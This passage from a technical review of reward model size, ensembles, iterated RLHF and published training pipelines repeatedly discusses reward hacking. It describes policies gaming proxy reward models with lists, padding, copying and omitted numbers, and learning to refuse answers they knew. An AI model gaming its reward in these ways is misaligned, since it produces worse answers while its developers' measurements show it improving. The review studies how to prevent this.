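A tenfold increase in parameters therefore cuts the loss by about 9%, given enough data. This loss measures how well the model identifies which answers share a source, and is only indirectly related to resistance to overoptimization.

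The released models have 1.8B and 7B parameters. The researchers used them in PPO training and averaged the policies' scores over 20 benchmarks. For an 8B InternLM3 policy that started at 56.5, the results were:

| Reward model | 1.8B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| With POLAR pre-training and a reference answer | 62.6 | 63.2 |
| With a reference answer only | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| Neither | 57.6 | 59.7 |

Here the pre-trained 1.8B model did better than the 7B model without pre-training, so data made up for a nearly fourfold difference in size. The reference answers also helped, which complicates the paper's main comparison. POLAR's 7B model trained better policies than the 72B WorldPM model, but WorldPM was not given reference answers during PPO.

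Reward model size still mattered after pre-training, but more for some policies than others. Moving from the 1.8B to the 7B POLAR model added about 0.6 points for the InternLM3 policy, 1.9 for a 32B Qwen policy and 3.6 for an 8B Llama policy. Dou and colleagues note that the two reward models performed about equally well on tests of human preference, so those tests would have given no reason to choose the larger one.

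Studies from 2026 cover a narrower range of sizes. *WildReward* (2026) trained reward models on feedback in real user conversations, and its 8B model consistently beat its 4B one. The researchers left larger models to future work because of the cost. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) reports that the Skywork-Reward-V2 models were trained on 26 million curated preference pairs. In Malik and colleagues' benchmark, the 8B Skywork model beat every 70B model, but the 3B Skywork model did much worse. Good data can therefore outweigh a large difference in size, though size still matters.

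Labels may also become less of a constraint. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) cites work by Fan and colleagues, who trained a text reward model without labels. They treated the real continuation of a web page as the better answer and continuations of other pages as worse ones.

### Fresh comparisons from the current policy

All of these reward models were trained before the policy, so however many comparisons they use, the policy can move toward answers the comparisons don't cover. Raychev and colleagues warn that this applies even to their gold judge, because agreeing with readers' votes on existing stories does not show that it judges a trained policy's stories reliably.

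In iterated RLHF, the developer stops partway, collects comparisons between the current policy's answers, trains a new reward model and continues. Gao and colleagues used their PPO law to predict the benefit. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances d = √KL covered in each round add up. If a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each round contributes

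(d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)).

Multiplying by k gives the total gold reward:

R = d · (α − β log d + β log k).

Splitting a distance d into k rounds raises the gold reward by βd log k over a single round. If α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single round peaks at d = 2.7 with a gold reward of 1.4. Splitting that distance into four rounds would raise the gold reward to 3.2.

In the PPO law, a larger reward model helps only by lowering β, and the formula implies that fresh data could have the same effect. At a given distance d, halving β is equivalent to using k = √d rounds. At 100 nats, where d is 10, about three rounds with the original reward model size would match a reward model with half the β. The gain from more rounds is proportional to β, so retraining should help most when the reward model is easy to exploit.

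If each of k rounds continued to its own peak, together they would reach k times the original peak reward, so a developer could raise quality without limit by adding rounds. Gao and colleagues did not test this and expected it to fail for large k. They also expected the law to break down when each round covers too short a distance.

### Four rounds of retraining

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi trained a 410M Pythia policy with PPO for four rounds, using proxy reward models with 70M or 160M parameters and a 7B gold reward model. Each round added preference comparisons for 1,000 prompts, and they repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

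In the first round, gold reward collapsed beyond a KL of about 200 nats and fell below its starting level. By the fourth round, gold reward stayed above that level even at high KL when each round restarted from the original policy. This held even for reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons. They were the same size as the first reward model and had no more data, so the improvement came from where the comparisons were drawn.

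Keeping all the comparisons worked better still, especially between 50 and 200 nats. A reward model trained on a sample of the same size from all the rounds did not do as well, so quantity mattered as well as freshness. The first reward model had only 1,000 comparisons, below the threshold of about 2,000 at which Gao and colleagues' reward models began to learn, and the fourth had 4,000. The study did not include a reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons from the starting policy, so we can't tell how much of the combined benefit came from quantity alone.

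The 160M reward models consistently did better than the 70M ones, so size still mattered after retraining. Returns diminished after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. The diminishing returns are consistent with the βd log k formula, under which the fourth round adds less than half as much as the second at a fixed total distance.

The best results came from restarting each round from the original policy, so distance did not accumulate across rounds as the formula assumes. When each round instead continued from the last policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to a loss of variety in the policy's answers. These results don't cleanly refute the formula, because it divides a fixed distance into shorter rounds, while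 every round in the experiment ran for the same 6,000 steps. They do suggest that a developer who wants to continue from the current policy should collect new comparisons before gold reward starts to fall.

### When data is the limit and when size is

WorldPM's fine-tuning results allow a direct comparison between adding data and adding parameters. WorldPM fine-tuned 7B and 72B models on preference datasets of about 7,000 and 800,000 comparisons, with and without first training on the 15 million forum pairs. The table gives the percentage of pairs each model ranked correctly, after a correction for style.

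| Test | 7B, 7,000 pairs | 7B, 800,000 pairs | 7B, forum pairs and 800,000 pairs | 72B, 7,000 pairs | 72B, 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | 71.0 | 79.0 | 80.2 | 69.9 | 79.4 |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 64.8 | 68.1 |
| Well-written wrong answers (OffsetBias) | 78.9 | 83.4 | 85.7 | 83.1 | 87.9 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 63.6 | 68.0 | 70.3 | 70.2 | 79.0 |
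| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 56.3 | 57.3 | 57.6 | 57.7 | 62.5 |

Performance was limited by data in mathematics and by model size in general knowledge and science. In mathematics, the 7B model trained on 800,000 comparisons beat the 72B model trained on 7,000 by nine points and almost matched a 72B model trained on the same 800,000. On general knowledge and science, even with nearly 16 million comparisons, the 7B model only equalled a 72B model trained on 7,000. This is probably because recognizing a correct answer to a factual question depends on knowledge from pre-training, which comparisons between answers to other questions cannot supply.

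The smaller and larger datasets also differ in their sources and annotators, so quantity doesn't explain all of the difference between them. The tests use fixed answers rather than answers from a policy in training.

A developer with only a few thousand comparisons is likely to benefit from collecting more, whatever the size of the reward model. At 300,000, doubling the number would raise √log M by less than 3%, so a larger reward model is usually a better use of money, particularly for tasks that require knowledge. If the reward model does well on the starting policy's answers but fails on later ones, a few thousand comparisons from the current policy may help more than a larger reward model or more of the original data.

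## Whether several small reward models can do the work of a large one

A developer who cannot use a larger reward model can train several small ones and combine their scores into a single reward. This combination, called an ensemble, usually trains a better policy than a single member would. It is harder to say whether an ensemble can also match one reward model with the same total number of parameters, and most studies of ensembles were not designed to test this.

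### Three ways to combine the scores

Ensembles rely on reward models making different mistakes. The members mostly agree on answers like those in the preference data, because the comparisons constrain their scores. They extrapolate differently on unfamiliar answers, so a wide spread of scores indicates that an answer's reward is unreliable.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues compared three rules for combining the scores r₁, …, r_k that k reward models give to the same answer:

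Mean: R = m = (1/k) · Σ rᵢ

Worst case: R = min rᵢ

Uncertainty-weighted: R = m − λ · (1/k) · Σ (rᵢ − m)²

The last rule subtracts the variance of the scores, and λ sets the price of disagreement. In this invented example, five reward models score three answers, and λ is 0.5:

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
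| Bad answer that exploits one model | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.1 | −0.61 |
| Bad answer that exploits all five | 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.99 |

The mean ranks the second answer above the good one because a single score of 5.0 outweighs four low ones. The other two rules rank the second answer last. All three rules rank the third answer first because all five models give it similarly high scores.

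The worst-case rule also requires the members to share a zero point. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't fix one, so a member could score every answer to some prompt 3 points lower than the others. The minimum would then always be that member's score, and the other four would have no effect. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by adding a small penalty to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair toward zero.

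### Five reward models against one

Coste and colleagues used a 1.4B policy, a 7B gold reward model and ensembles of five proxy reward models. The proxies had 7M, 44M or 1.3B parameters. The members of an ensemble trained on the same comparisons and differed only in the random seed, which set the starting values of the output layer and the order of the data. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels, roughly the rate at which human raters disagree.

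The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 answers per prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. Ensembles of 44M-parameter reward models finished up to about 30% above the average single reward model with clean labels, and up to about 75% above it with noisy ones. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules showed no overoptimization. Averaging the members' scores did lead to overoptimization with noisy labels, as the example above would suggest.

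Using several reward models helps partly because it protects against an unlucky training run. When the researchers optimized against each 44M member separately, some led to overoptimization and others did not, although their validation losses were close. The member with the highest loss was among those that did not. This counts against Gao and colleagues' suggestion that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust. It also means that a developer who trains only one reward model can't easily tell whether it will lead to overoptimization.

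Under PPO without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not remove it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 removed it with no notable loss of quality. With a single reward model, removing it took a penalty of 0.2, and the policy improved much less. In a longer test of 10,000 steps, policies trained with the ensembles and the small penalty stayed close to their best gold reward.

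The spread of the members' scores during PPO supports this explanation. With noisy labels, their variance grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only about 20% when it trained on the uncertainty-weighted reward. The policy trained on the mean had moved toward answers that some members overrated.

The benefit of ensembling did not shrink as the member models grew. With noisy labels, the gold model scored best-of-n answers chosen by the uncertainty-weighted ensemble above those chosen by a single member 61% of the time for 7M-parameter members, 58% for 44M and 74% for 1.3B. Under PPO the figures were 59%, 63% and 63%, though the 1.3B runs lasted twice as long because the policy changed more slowly. Ensembles of 44M-parameter models also helped at every amount of preference data the researchers tried. They concluded that the gains from ensembling add to those from a larger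 reward model.

They did not compare an ensemble with a single model of the same total size. This would have been awkward for the largest members, since five 1.3B models have 6.5B parameters in total, almost as many as the gold model.

The sample answers are also a reason to be careful with these results, because the ensemble removed padding but left factual errors. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained with PPO against a single reward model kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. The policies trained on the two cautious rules did not repeat themselves, but one put the airport 43 miles from Seattle and the other 70, when it is about 14 miles from downtown.

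### Members that share pretraining

Coste and colleagues' ensemble members all started from the same pretrained network, so they all inherited its errors. To find out how much this matters, Eisenstein and colleagues at Google pretrained T5 language models from scratch, five times at each of three sizes (220M, 770M and 3B). The five runs differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times on each task's preference data, giving 25 reward models per size and task.

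The 25 models' accuracies on held-out comparisons typically varied by about one percentage point or less, but their scores differed much more on the answers that best-of-n selected. In one test, a 3B reward model picked the best of 64 summaries and scored its picks 2.21 points above its average for unselected summaries. That gain was 89% as large under reward models from the same pretraining run and only 76% as large under models from other pretraining runs. About a seventh of the gain measured by the same-run models was therefore probably error from their shared pretraining.

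Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members were pretrained separately. In best-of-64 summarization with 3B reward models, answers chosen by a single model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time, according to a larger T5 reward model. The rate was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared pretraining and 90.0% for one whose members were pretrained separately. Separately pretrained ensembles also did best under PPO, and by the larger T5 model's scores they overoptimized only when their members had 220M parameters. Evaluation with PaLM 2, which was trained differently, showed more overoptimization in the same PPO runs, which suggests that the T5 evaluator shared some of the ensemble members' errors.

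The rule for combining scores mattered less here than in Coste and colleagues' experiments. Taking the mean usually worked best or close to it, and taking the lowest score was generally worse. Cautious rules did slightly better only for the smaller summarization models. Label noise is one likely reason for the difference, since in Coste and colleagues' experiments the mean failed in best-of-n only after they flipped a quarter of the labels.

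### A comparison at nearly equal size

The model sizes in Eisenstein and colleagues' study allow a comparison between an ensemble and a single large model, although the study was not designed for it. Five 220M models have 1.1B parameters in total, somewhat more than one 770M model, and five 770M models have 3.85B, somewhat more than one 3B model. The table uses the results in their appendix for ensembles that average the scores, and for PPO the table gives the highest reward across the KL penalties they tried.

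| Reward model | Summaries, best-of-64 win rate | Dialogue, best-of-32 win rate | Summaries, PPO reward | Dialogue, PPO reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five 220M, shared pretraining | 70.0% | 74.1% | −0.39 | 1.50 |
| Five 220M, separate pretraining | 72.1% | 75.2% | −0.34 | 1.75 |
| One 770M | 79.2% | 75.9% | 1.51 | 1.83 |
| Five 770M, shared pretraining | 81.4% | 77.6% | 1.66 | 2.20 |
| Five 770M, separate pretraining | 85.0% | 79.2% | 2.04 | 2.29 |
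| One 3B | 85.3% | 77.9% | 1.73 | 2.32 |

Ensembles with shared pretraining did worse in all eight comparisons with a single model that had fewer parameters than the whole ensemble. Ensembles with separate pretraining did worse in six, several of them narrowly, and better in two, both with 770M members. The failure was clearest in summarization under PPO, where every ensemble of 220M models did much worse than a single 770M model. If a model is too small to score outputs well, adding more models of that size does not help much.

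These comparisons have weaknesses. The evaluator is a larger T5 model trained on the same preference data, which could favour a 3B model over smaller ones. The single-model figures are averages over individual reward models, and the best KL penalty sometimes differed between the ensemble and the single model. Gaps of a percentage point or less should count as ties. Even so, the results give little evidence that five small models fine-tuned from the same network can replace a large one.

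### Exploits that every member rewarded

Ensemble members shared many errors even when they were pretrained separately. Eisenstein and colleagues examined the answers that policies produced after PPO and found several exploits that both the individual members and their ensemble rewarded.

- In dialogue, about half of the ensemble-trained policy's answers took the form of a list. Only about 8% of the answers in the preference data did, whether people had preferred or rejected them.
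- In summarization, the summaries doubled in length and copied passages about twice as long from the source text. People had only slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying.
- In a task that rewarded factual consistency with a news article, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers. A summary that makes fewer specific claims has fewer chances to contradict its source.

The researchers' explanation is that an ensemble detects uncertainty best near the boundary between good and bad answers in its training data. Far from that data, every member may extrapolate the same rule. If all five have learned that slightly longer summaries are slightly better, they will all give a very long one a very high score. The policy then receives a high score with little spread between members, which was supposed to indicate a reliable reward.

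### Counting independent members

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a formula for how much shared errors cost. Suppose J members have errors of equal variance σ², with an average correlation of ρ between any two. The error in their mean score then has variance

σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J) = σ²/J_eff, where J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

J_eff is the number of independent members that would perform as well as the ensemble. With a correlation of ρ = 0.5, five members have a J_eff of 1.67, and adding more can never raise it above 1/ρ, which is 2. In an audit of small reward models from three families, four members had a J_eff of only about 1.5. This implies a correlation of about 0.56, so even a hundred more members like them would not raise J_eff to 2.

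For best-of-n, the formula translates into a number of samples. Afrin and Shihab prove that, if the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the score of the selected answer exceeds its true quality on average by at most

√(2v · log n),

where v is the variance of the ensemble's error, leaving aside any offset that applies equally to every answer to the prompt. Raising the effective number of members from 1 to 1.5 divides v by 1.5, which allows log n to rise by half before the bound returns to its old value. A developer who trusted one reward model with 100 samples could therefore trust the four together with 1,000. This is worth having for best-of-n, but it adds only about 2.3 nats of optimization. The result does not cover a policy that keeps changing in response to the reward, as in PPO.

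They also prove that disagreement between reward models cannot reveal an error they all share. If five reward models all give an answer a score of 3, its true quality may be 3, or it may be 1 with all five overrating it by 2. Only outside evidence about quality can distinguish the two cases. However, random noise in the reference score looks exactly like an error that all the models share. Afrin and Shihab's reference in the audit was another learned model, so their figure of 1.5 may be too low.

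A second experiment avoided that difficulty by using math problems with known answers. A 360M model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and the researchers tried all 31 panels that could be formed from five reward models. The full panel picked a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than single members did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). None of the more elaborate rules for combining scores, including taking the worst case and penalizing uncertainty, clearly beat the plain mean. Only 3% of the 360M model's solutions were correct, so differences between the rules would have been hard to see.

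### Shared bodies, adapters and averaged weights

A full ensemble multiplies the compute needed for scoring by the number of members. Several methods from 2023 and 2024 try to keep the benefit with less compute.

An ensemble takes the least compute when its members share almost all their parameters. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) gave one language model three output layers, or heads, and used the lowest of the three scores as the reward. Each extra head adds only a few thousand parameters, and one forward pass produces all the scores. With a 1.3B policy and reward model and a 6.7B gold model, PPO reached a gold reward similar to that from three separate reward models, while training on a single reward model led to the usual decline in gold reward. The shared model also needed one pass through the preference data instead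 of three.

It is surprising that this worked so well, because three heads on one body use the same internal features and so should share even more errors than fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model. Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that disagreement among heads on a shared body was only weakly related to actual error in summarization. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that their more open-ended prompts explain the difference. The full ensemble they compared against was also a fairly weak baseline, since it had three members and Coste and colleagues had found a noticeable gain from a fourth.

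Low-rank adapters allow the members to differ more. An adapter leaves the pretrained weights frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices to some of them, so the members can share one copy of the pretrained weights in memory. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Five members still need five passes, because each adapter changes the signals inside the network. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of adapters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of heads.

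Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, merged the members before using them. They fine-tuned several reward models from one pretrained network, with different data orders, learning rates, dropout rates and starting checkpoints, and then averaged the weights:

φ = (1/M) · Σ φᵢ.

Averaging the weights of several reward models produces one model of the original size, with no extra memory or scoring time. This works because the models are fine-tuned from a shared starting point, which keeps their weights close enough that the weights between them also give good models. Without that closeness, averaging two neural networks would normally produce a useless model. The need for a shared starting point rules out separate pretraining, the source of diversity that had helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

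Ramé and colleagues trained summarization policies against averages of two, six and ten reward models. A policy trained on a weight-averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons with one trained on the best single reward model, according to the large language model that had also labelled the preference data. Averaging ten models delayed the decline longer than averaging six but did not raise the peak, perhaps because the last four added were less accurate. The gain in training was out of proportion to the gain in accuracy, since averaging two reward models improved accuracy on a test set of unfamiliar summaries by less than one percentage point.

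Averaging weights also did better than averaging scores, although the ensemble in that comparison had only two members. When the researchers corrupted 25% of the labels, the weight-averaged model memorized fewer of the wrong ones. They explain this with a simplified model in which each run learns a given feature with probability p. Averaging many runs' scores makes the feature's influence proportional to p, while averaging their weights makes it proportional to p². A feature that 90% of runs learn therefore has 81 times the influence of one that 10% learn under weight averaging, compared with 9 times under score averaging.

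By the same calculation, weight averaging almost removes errors peculiar to one run, but an error that every run learns has p = 1 and is not reduced. Every run is likely to learn a preference for length or lists. Weight averaging should therefore help with noisy labels but do little about the exploits that Eisenstein and colleagues found in every ensemble member.

### Panels of generative judges

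The early experiments used reward models of at most about 3B parameters, usually derived from a common model. Judges from different developers have different architectures and pretraining data, so their errors might be more independent. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) tested this during reinforcement learning with judges of 8B to 13B parameters.

The researchers trained two policies, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer received a reward of 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" received 0.5. At their default settings, some judges accept too many wrong answers to teach a policy when to abstain, so the researchers raised each judge's threshold until it accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers.

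At that threshold, the judges often rejected correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Rome for the Roman Empire. The training set had 12 such questions that the policy answered correctly. One judge rejected 11 of those answers, and after training, Llama refused to answer 98% of the unseen questions about former-state capitals whose answers it had known. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it still gave the right capital for most of them.

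Combining judges into a panel did not stop them from rejecting correct answers. Four judges from four developers mostly made the same mistakes. When one rejected a correct answer, at least two others did too in 76% to 88% of cases. A panel of five that decided by majority, set to the same strictness, still rejected ten or eleven of the 12 training answers. The policies trained with it then refused to name 85% and 95% of the capitals they had known. For the Qwen policy, the panel was worse than any of the four judges alone. After training with those, it had lost 53% to 82% of the capitals.

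This failure differs from ordinary overoptimization because the policy stopped giving good answers instead of learning to give bad ones that score well. The failure also depends on strict thresholds, although Llama already lost about 40% of these capitals with two of the four judges when they accepted as many answers as the answer key did. Still, it shows that judges from separate developers can share errors on a whole category of questions, and that a vote passes those errors on to the policy.

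A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did better alone than the panel of five smaller judges. With Sonnet as the judge, neither policy gave up any of the former-state capitals, and both chose more sensibly when to abstain than they had before training. This is not a fair test of one large judge against several small ones, because the five smaller judges have about 54B parameters between them, while Sonnet's size is not public and it used its default threshold rather than the strict one. Lack of knowledge does not fully explain the smaller judges' failure, since the Qwen judge gave "Rome" a probability of 0.96 of being the right capital for the Roman Republic, but at the 35% threshold it accepted only answers it rated above 0.98.

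Yue and Vance also found a method that can replace a panel and needs no judge or labels. They sampled 32 answers from the untrained policy, then rewarded it during training for giving the most common one, or for abstaining when the samples disagreed. The resulting policies scored about as well on new questions as those trained with the answer key, and they declined to answer only about one in ten of the questions about capitals. The method needs short answers that a program can match, so it would not work directly for essays or open-ended advice.

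### What an ensemble costs

The table compares the options for J members of N parameters each with a single model of the same total size.

| Option | Weights in memory | Passes to score one answer | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model of J × N parameters | J × N | 1 large | 1 large run |
| Separate members, shared pretraining | J × N | J small | 1 small run |
| Separate members, separate pretraining | J × N | J small | J small runs |
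| Shared body with J heads | about N | 1 small | 1 small run |
| Shared body with J adapters | slightly more than N | J small | 1 small run |
| Averaged weights | N | 1 small | 1 small run |

A full ensemble uses about as much memory and computation as one model of the same total size. At two bytes per parameter, five 7B reward models take up 70 gigabytes, the same as one 35B model. A training step with 8,000 answers needs 40,000 passes through a 7B model, about as much computation as 8,000 passes through a 35B model. The ensemble is easier to spread across machines, since its members can run separately until their scores are combined, and a developer can fine-tune them one at a time on smaller hardware.

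Coste and colleagues argued for ensembles mainly because they save pretraining. A larger reward model needs a larger pretrained model, while an ensemble needs only more fine-tuning. This matters less to developers who can download a larger model from the same family, and most to those who already use the largest model available. The best ensembles used separately pretrained models, which gives up much of the saving, because pretraining five small models takes about as much computation as pretraining one model five times their size on the same amount of text.

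If a larger pretrained model exists and the developer has enough compute to run it as the reward model, the evidence favours it over a full ensemble of the same total size. Weight averaging and shared heads don't require choosing between the two, because they take about as much compute to run as one ensemble member. A developer can apply either to the largest reward model that fits in memory. Weight averaging mainly requires extra fine-tuning runs, and extra heads add almost no compute.

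## Reward model and policy sizes in published training pipelines

Developers of released language models have used reward models from about one-thirtieth to ten times the size of the policy. OpenAI trained the 175B version of InstructGPT against a 6B reward model (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Google's reward model for *Gemma 2* (2024) was about ten times as large as the policy, and NVIDIA used a 72B reward model for the 8B policy in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025). The reward model and policy are the same size in NVIDIA's earlier *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024). Meta trained reward models of several sizes for *Llama 2* (2023).

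| Year | Source | Policy | Reward model | Ratio | Kind of reward model | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | 1.3B, 6B, 175B | 6B | 4.6, 1, 0.03 | Scalar | Stable training, less compute, good starting point for the value network |
| 2022 | Bai and colleagues | 13M to 52B | Same as policy, or 52B | 1, or up to 4,000 | Scalar | To compare robustness across sizes |
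| 2023 | *Llama 2* | 7B to 70B | Several, up to 70B | No single ratio | Two scalar models, for helpfulness and safety | Larger ones were more accurate on the same data |
| 2024 | *Gemma 2* | 2B, 9B, 27B | About 10 times the policy | About 10 | Trained on preference data | A focus on multi-turn conversation, with no separate reason for the size |
| 2024 | *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* | 340B | 340B | 1 | Five scores, added with weights | Strength of the shared base model |
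| 2025 | *Nemotron-Cascade* | 8B, 14B | 72B | 9, 5.1 | Scalar | Copes better with unfamiliar answers, less swayed by style |

The table leaves out the DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and Qwen policies, so it does not cover the whole field in 2026.

Some of the ratios are also less exact than they look. Google gives the size of Gemma 2's reward model only relative to the policy, so it is unclear whether each of the three policies had its own reward model. In rejection sampling, a reward model picks the best of several answers and the policy then trains on it. Meta used its 70B policy to generate these answers and trained the smaller Llama 2 policies on the selected ones, so the size of the smaller policies did not affect the sampling. NVIDIA used the 340B reward model to filter dialogues and rank answers for a preference dataset, which exposes its errors to less optimization than a long PPO run would.

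### Why InstructGPT had a small reward model

OpenAI's researchers expected that a 175B reward model could predict human choices better than a 6B one, but they chose 6B, partly because training at 175B was less stable. The 6B models trained well over a wide range of learning rates and, in preliminary experiments, led to equally strong policies, though the researchers give no figures for the policy comparison.

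Instability mattered because OpenAI used the reward model's weights to initialize the value network, which predicts the score of an unfinished answer. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a reproduction of OpenAI's summarization work, describes the trained value network as effectively a reward model for single tokens. Initializing it from the reward model can improve the policy's first updates and reduce drift.

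A value network that starts from the reward model has to be the same size, and it costs more to run. By the usual rule of thumb, reading or generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter and training on it takes about 6. For every token in an answer, PPO then needs roughly

- 8 operations per policy parameter (2 to generate the token, 6 to train on it),
- 2 per parameter of the frozen starting policy, for the KL penalty,
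- 2 per reward model parameter,
- 8 per value network parameter (2 to predict, 6 to train).

With P parameters in the policy and R in the reward model, the total is 10P + 10R. For the 175B policy, moving from a 6B to a 175B reward model would therefore have almost doubled the computation. For the 1.3B policy, it would have multiplied the computation by about 24. (These estimates leave out the pretraining text that OpenAI mixed into some runs.)

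The value network needs much more memory than the reward model, because training it requires gradients, a high-precision copy of the weights and the optimizer's running averages. This takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so a 6B value network needs about 96 gigabytes and a 175B one needs about 2.8 terabytes. The frozen reward model needs 2 bytes per parameter.

OpenAI used one reward model and one value network for all three policies partly to make policy sizes easier to compare.

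Some developers still initialize the value network from a reward model. *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI's account of its open training recipe, does so even in a stage where a program checks the answers and the reward model gives no reward. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) trains a reward model to score unfinished answers consistently, so that one frozen model can serve as both reward model and value network. In the paper's PPO runs, an ordinary value network needed 20 to 30 steps to become accurate.

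### Scoring cost without a value network

GRPO has no value network, so using a large reward model takes much less compute than it did for InstructGPT. NVIDIA trained Nemotron-Cascade with GRPO and no KL penalty, so it didn't need a copy of the starting policy either.

Reasoning models further reduce the share of compute used for scoring. When a Nemotron-Cascade policy reasoned before answering, NVIDIA sent only the final answer to the reward model. If an 8B policy generates 6,000 tokens, of which the last 600 are the answer, generating and training on all 6,000 takes about 384 trillion operations by the same rule of thumb. A 72B reward model reads the answer with about 86 trillion, less than a quarter as many. Under PPO, a 72B value network would have to process all 6,000 tokens, using nine times as much compute as the policy.

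A large reward model takes up memory, so *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) recommends running it on a separate server, which the training program calls whenever it needs a score. The machines that train the policy then don't have to hold the reward model's weights.

The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can also limit the choice of models. Malik and colleagues wanted to run PPO with a range of reward models but used only those that shared the policy's tokenizer, because mixing tokenizers is complicated to implement. A value network makes a prediction at each of the policy's tokens, so it has to use the same tokenizer. A reward model that only scores finished answers can take them as plain text, which makes it easier to use a large one from another model family.

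### Starting from the policy's own checkpoint

Meta started Llama 2's reward models from checkpoints of the chat model. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models*, this was meant to avoid an information mismatch by giving both models the same pre-training knowledge. If a policy has learned the date of a treaty but its reward model has not, the reward model can't distinguish the right date from a plausible wrong one, and training may reward whichever answer sounds more confident.

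A reward model that starts from the policy's checkpoint is the same size as the policy. The reasoning behind this choice would also allow a larger reward model, since a larger model from the same family would probably have all of the policy's knowledge and more. The 340B Nemotron-4 models also shared a base model, but NVIDIA had no larger model in that family.

Evidence is mixed on whether the starting checkpoint matters. OpenAI's final 6B reward model began as a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on public language datasets, a choice the researchers say was mostly for historical reasons. They got similar results when they started from plain GPT-3 or from the model trained on human demonstrations. But NVIDIA found large differences between starting models of the same size. A reward model built on Qwen2.5 14B scored 93.2% on RewardBench. One built on the newer Qwen3 14B scored 91.7% with its reasoning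 mode off and 46.4% with it on, which is worse than guessing. NVIDIA's researchers suspect that Qwen3's training had focused on mathematics and code at the expense of general preferences.

These scores are consistent with the view that size is a proxy for accuracy. NVIDIA compared the starting models only on the benchmark, so the scores do not show whether the Qwen3 reward models would have trained worse policies.

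### Size comparisons in developers' reports

*Nemotron-Cascade* contains the most detailed comparison of reward model sizes. NVIDIA trained four Qwen2.5 models on the same 82,000 preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench.

| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on hard chat questions |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 92.0% | 85.1% |
| 14B | 93.2% | 87.7% |
| 32B | 93.6% | 89.0% |
| 72B | 95.2% | 89.7% |

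A tenfold increase in size removed about 40% of the errors. A model that started from WorldPM, the 72B model already trained on 15 million forum comparisons, was ahead early in training but finished at 94.1%, slightly below the ordinary 72B model. The forum data therefore gave no lasting benefit on this test.

The researchers then used reward models from 7B to 72B to train the same 7B policy, AceReason-Nemotron-1.0. The largest reward model produced the best results on Arena Hard after a correction for style. With the 7B reward model, the policy's score dropped substantially under that correction because, as the training curves showed, the policy had raised its reward by writing longer answers. Answer length was much more stable with the 72B reward model.

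The size of the reward model also affected other skills. The policy trained with the 72B reward model scored about 3 points higher on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, than the one trained with the 7B reward model, although the training prompts included no mathematics. Coding scores were within 1 point of each other, but a figure caption in the same paper describes a noticeable loss of coding ability with smaller reward models.

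This experiment used only one policy size, so it can't separate the effect of the reward model's absolute size from the effect of its size relative to the policy.

NVIDIA's training with the 7B reward model tended to collapse, which illustrates a drawback of choosing a small reward model. The researchers added restraints to delay the collapse. All three runs below had a small KL penalty. One averaged the loss over each answer before averaging over answers, which discouraged long answers, and another also limited extreme rewards.

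| Restraints with the 7B reward model | Step of the best checkpoint | Arena Hard | Arena Hard, corrected for style |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 |
| KL penalty, loss averaged by answer | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 |
| KL penalty, loss averaged by answer, limited rewards | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 |

The restraints kept training useful for almost three times as many steps. But between the last two runs, the ordinary score rose by 2.1 points while the corrected score fell by 0.8. Some of the extra training may have gone toward style, although a difference this small could also be noise.

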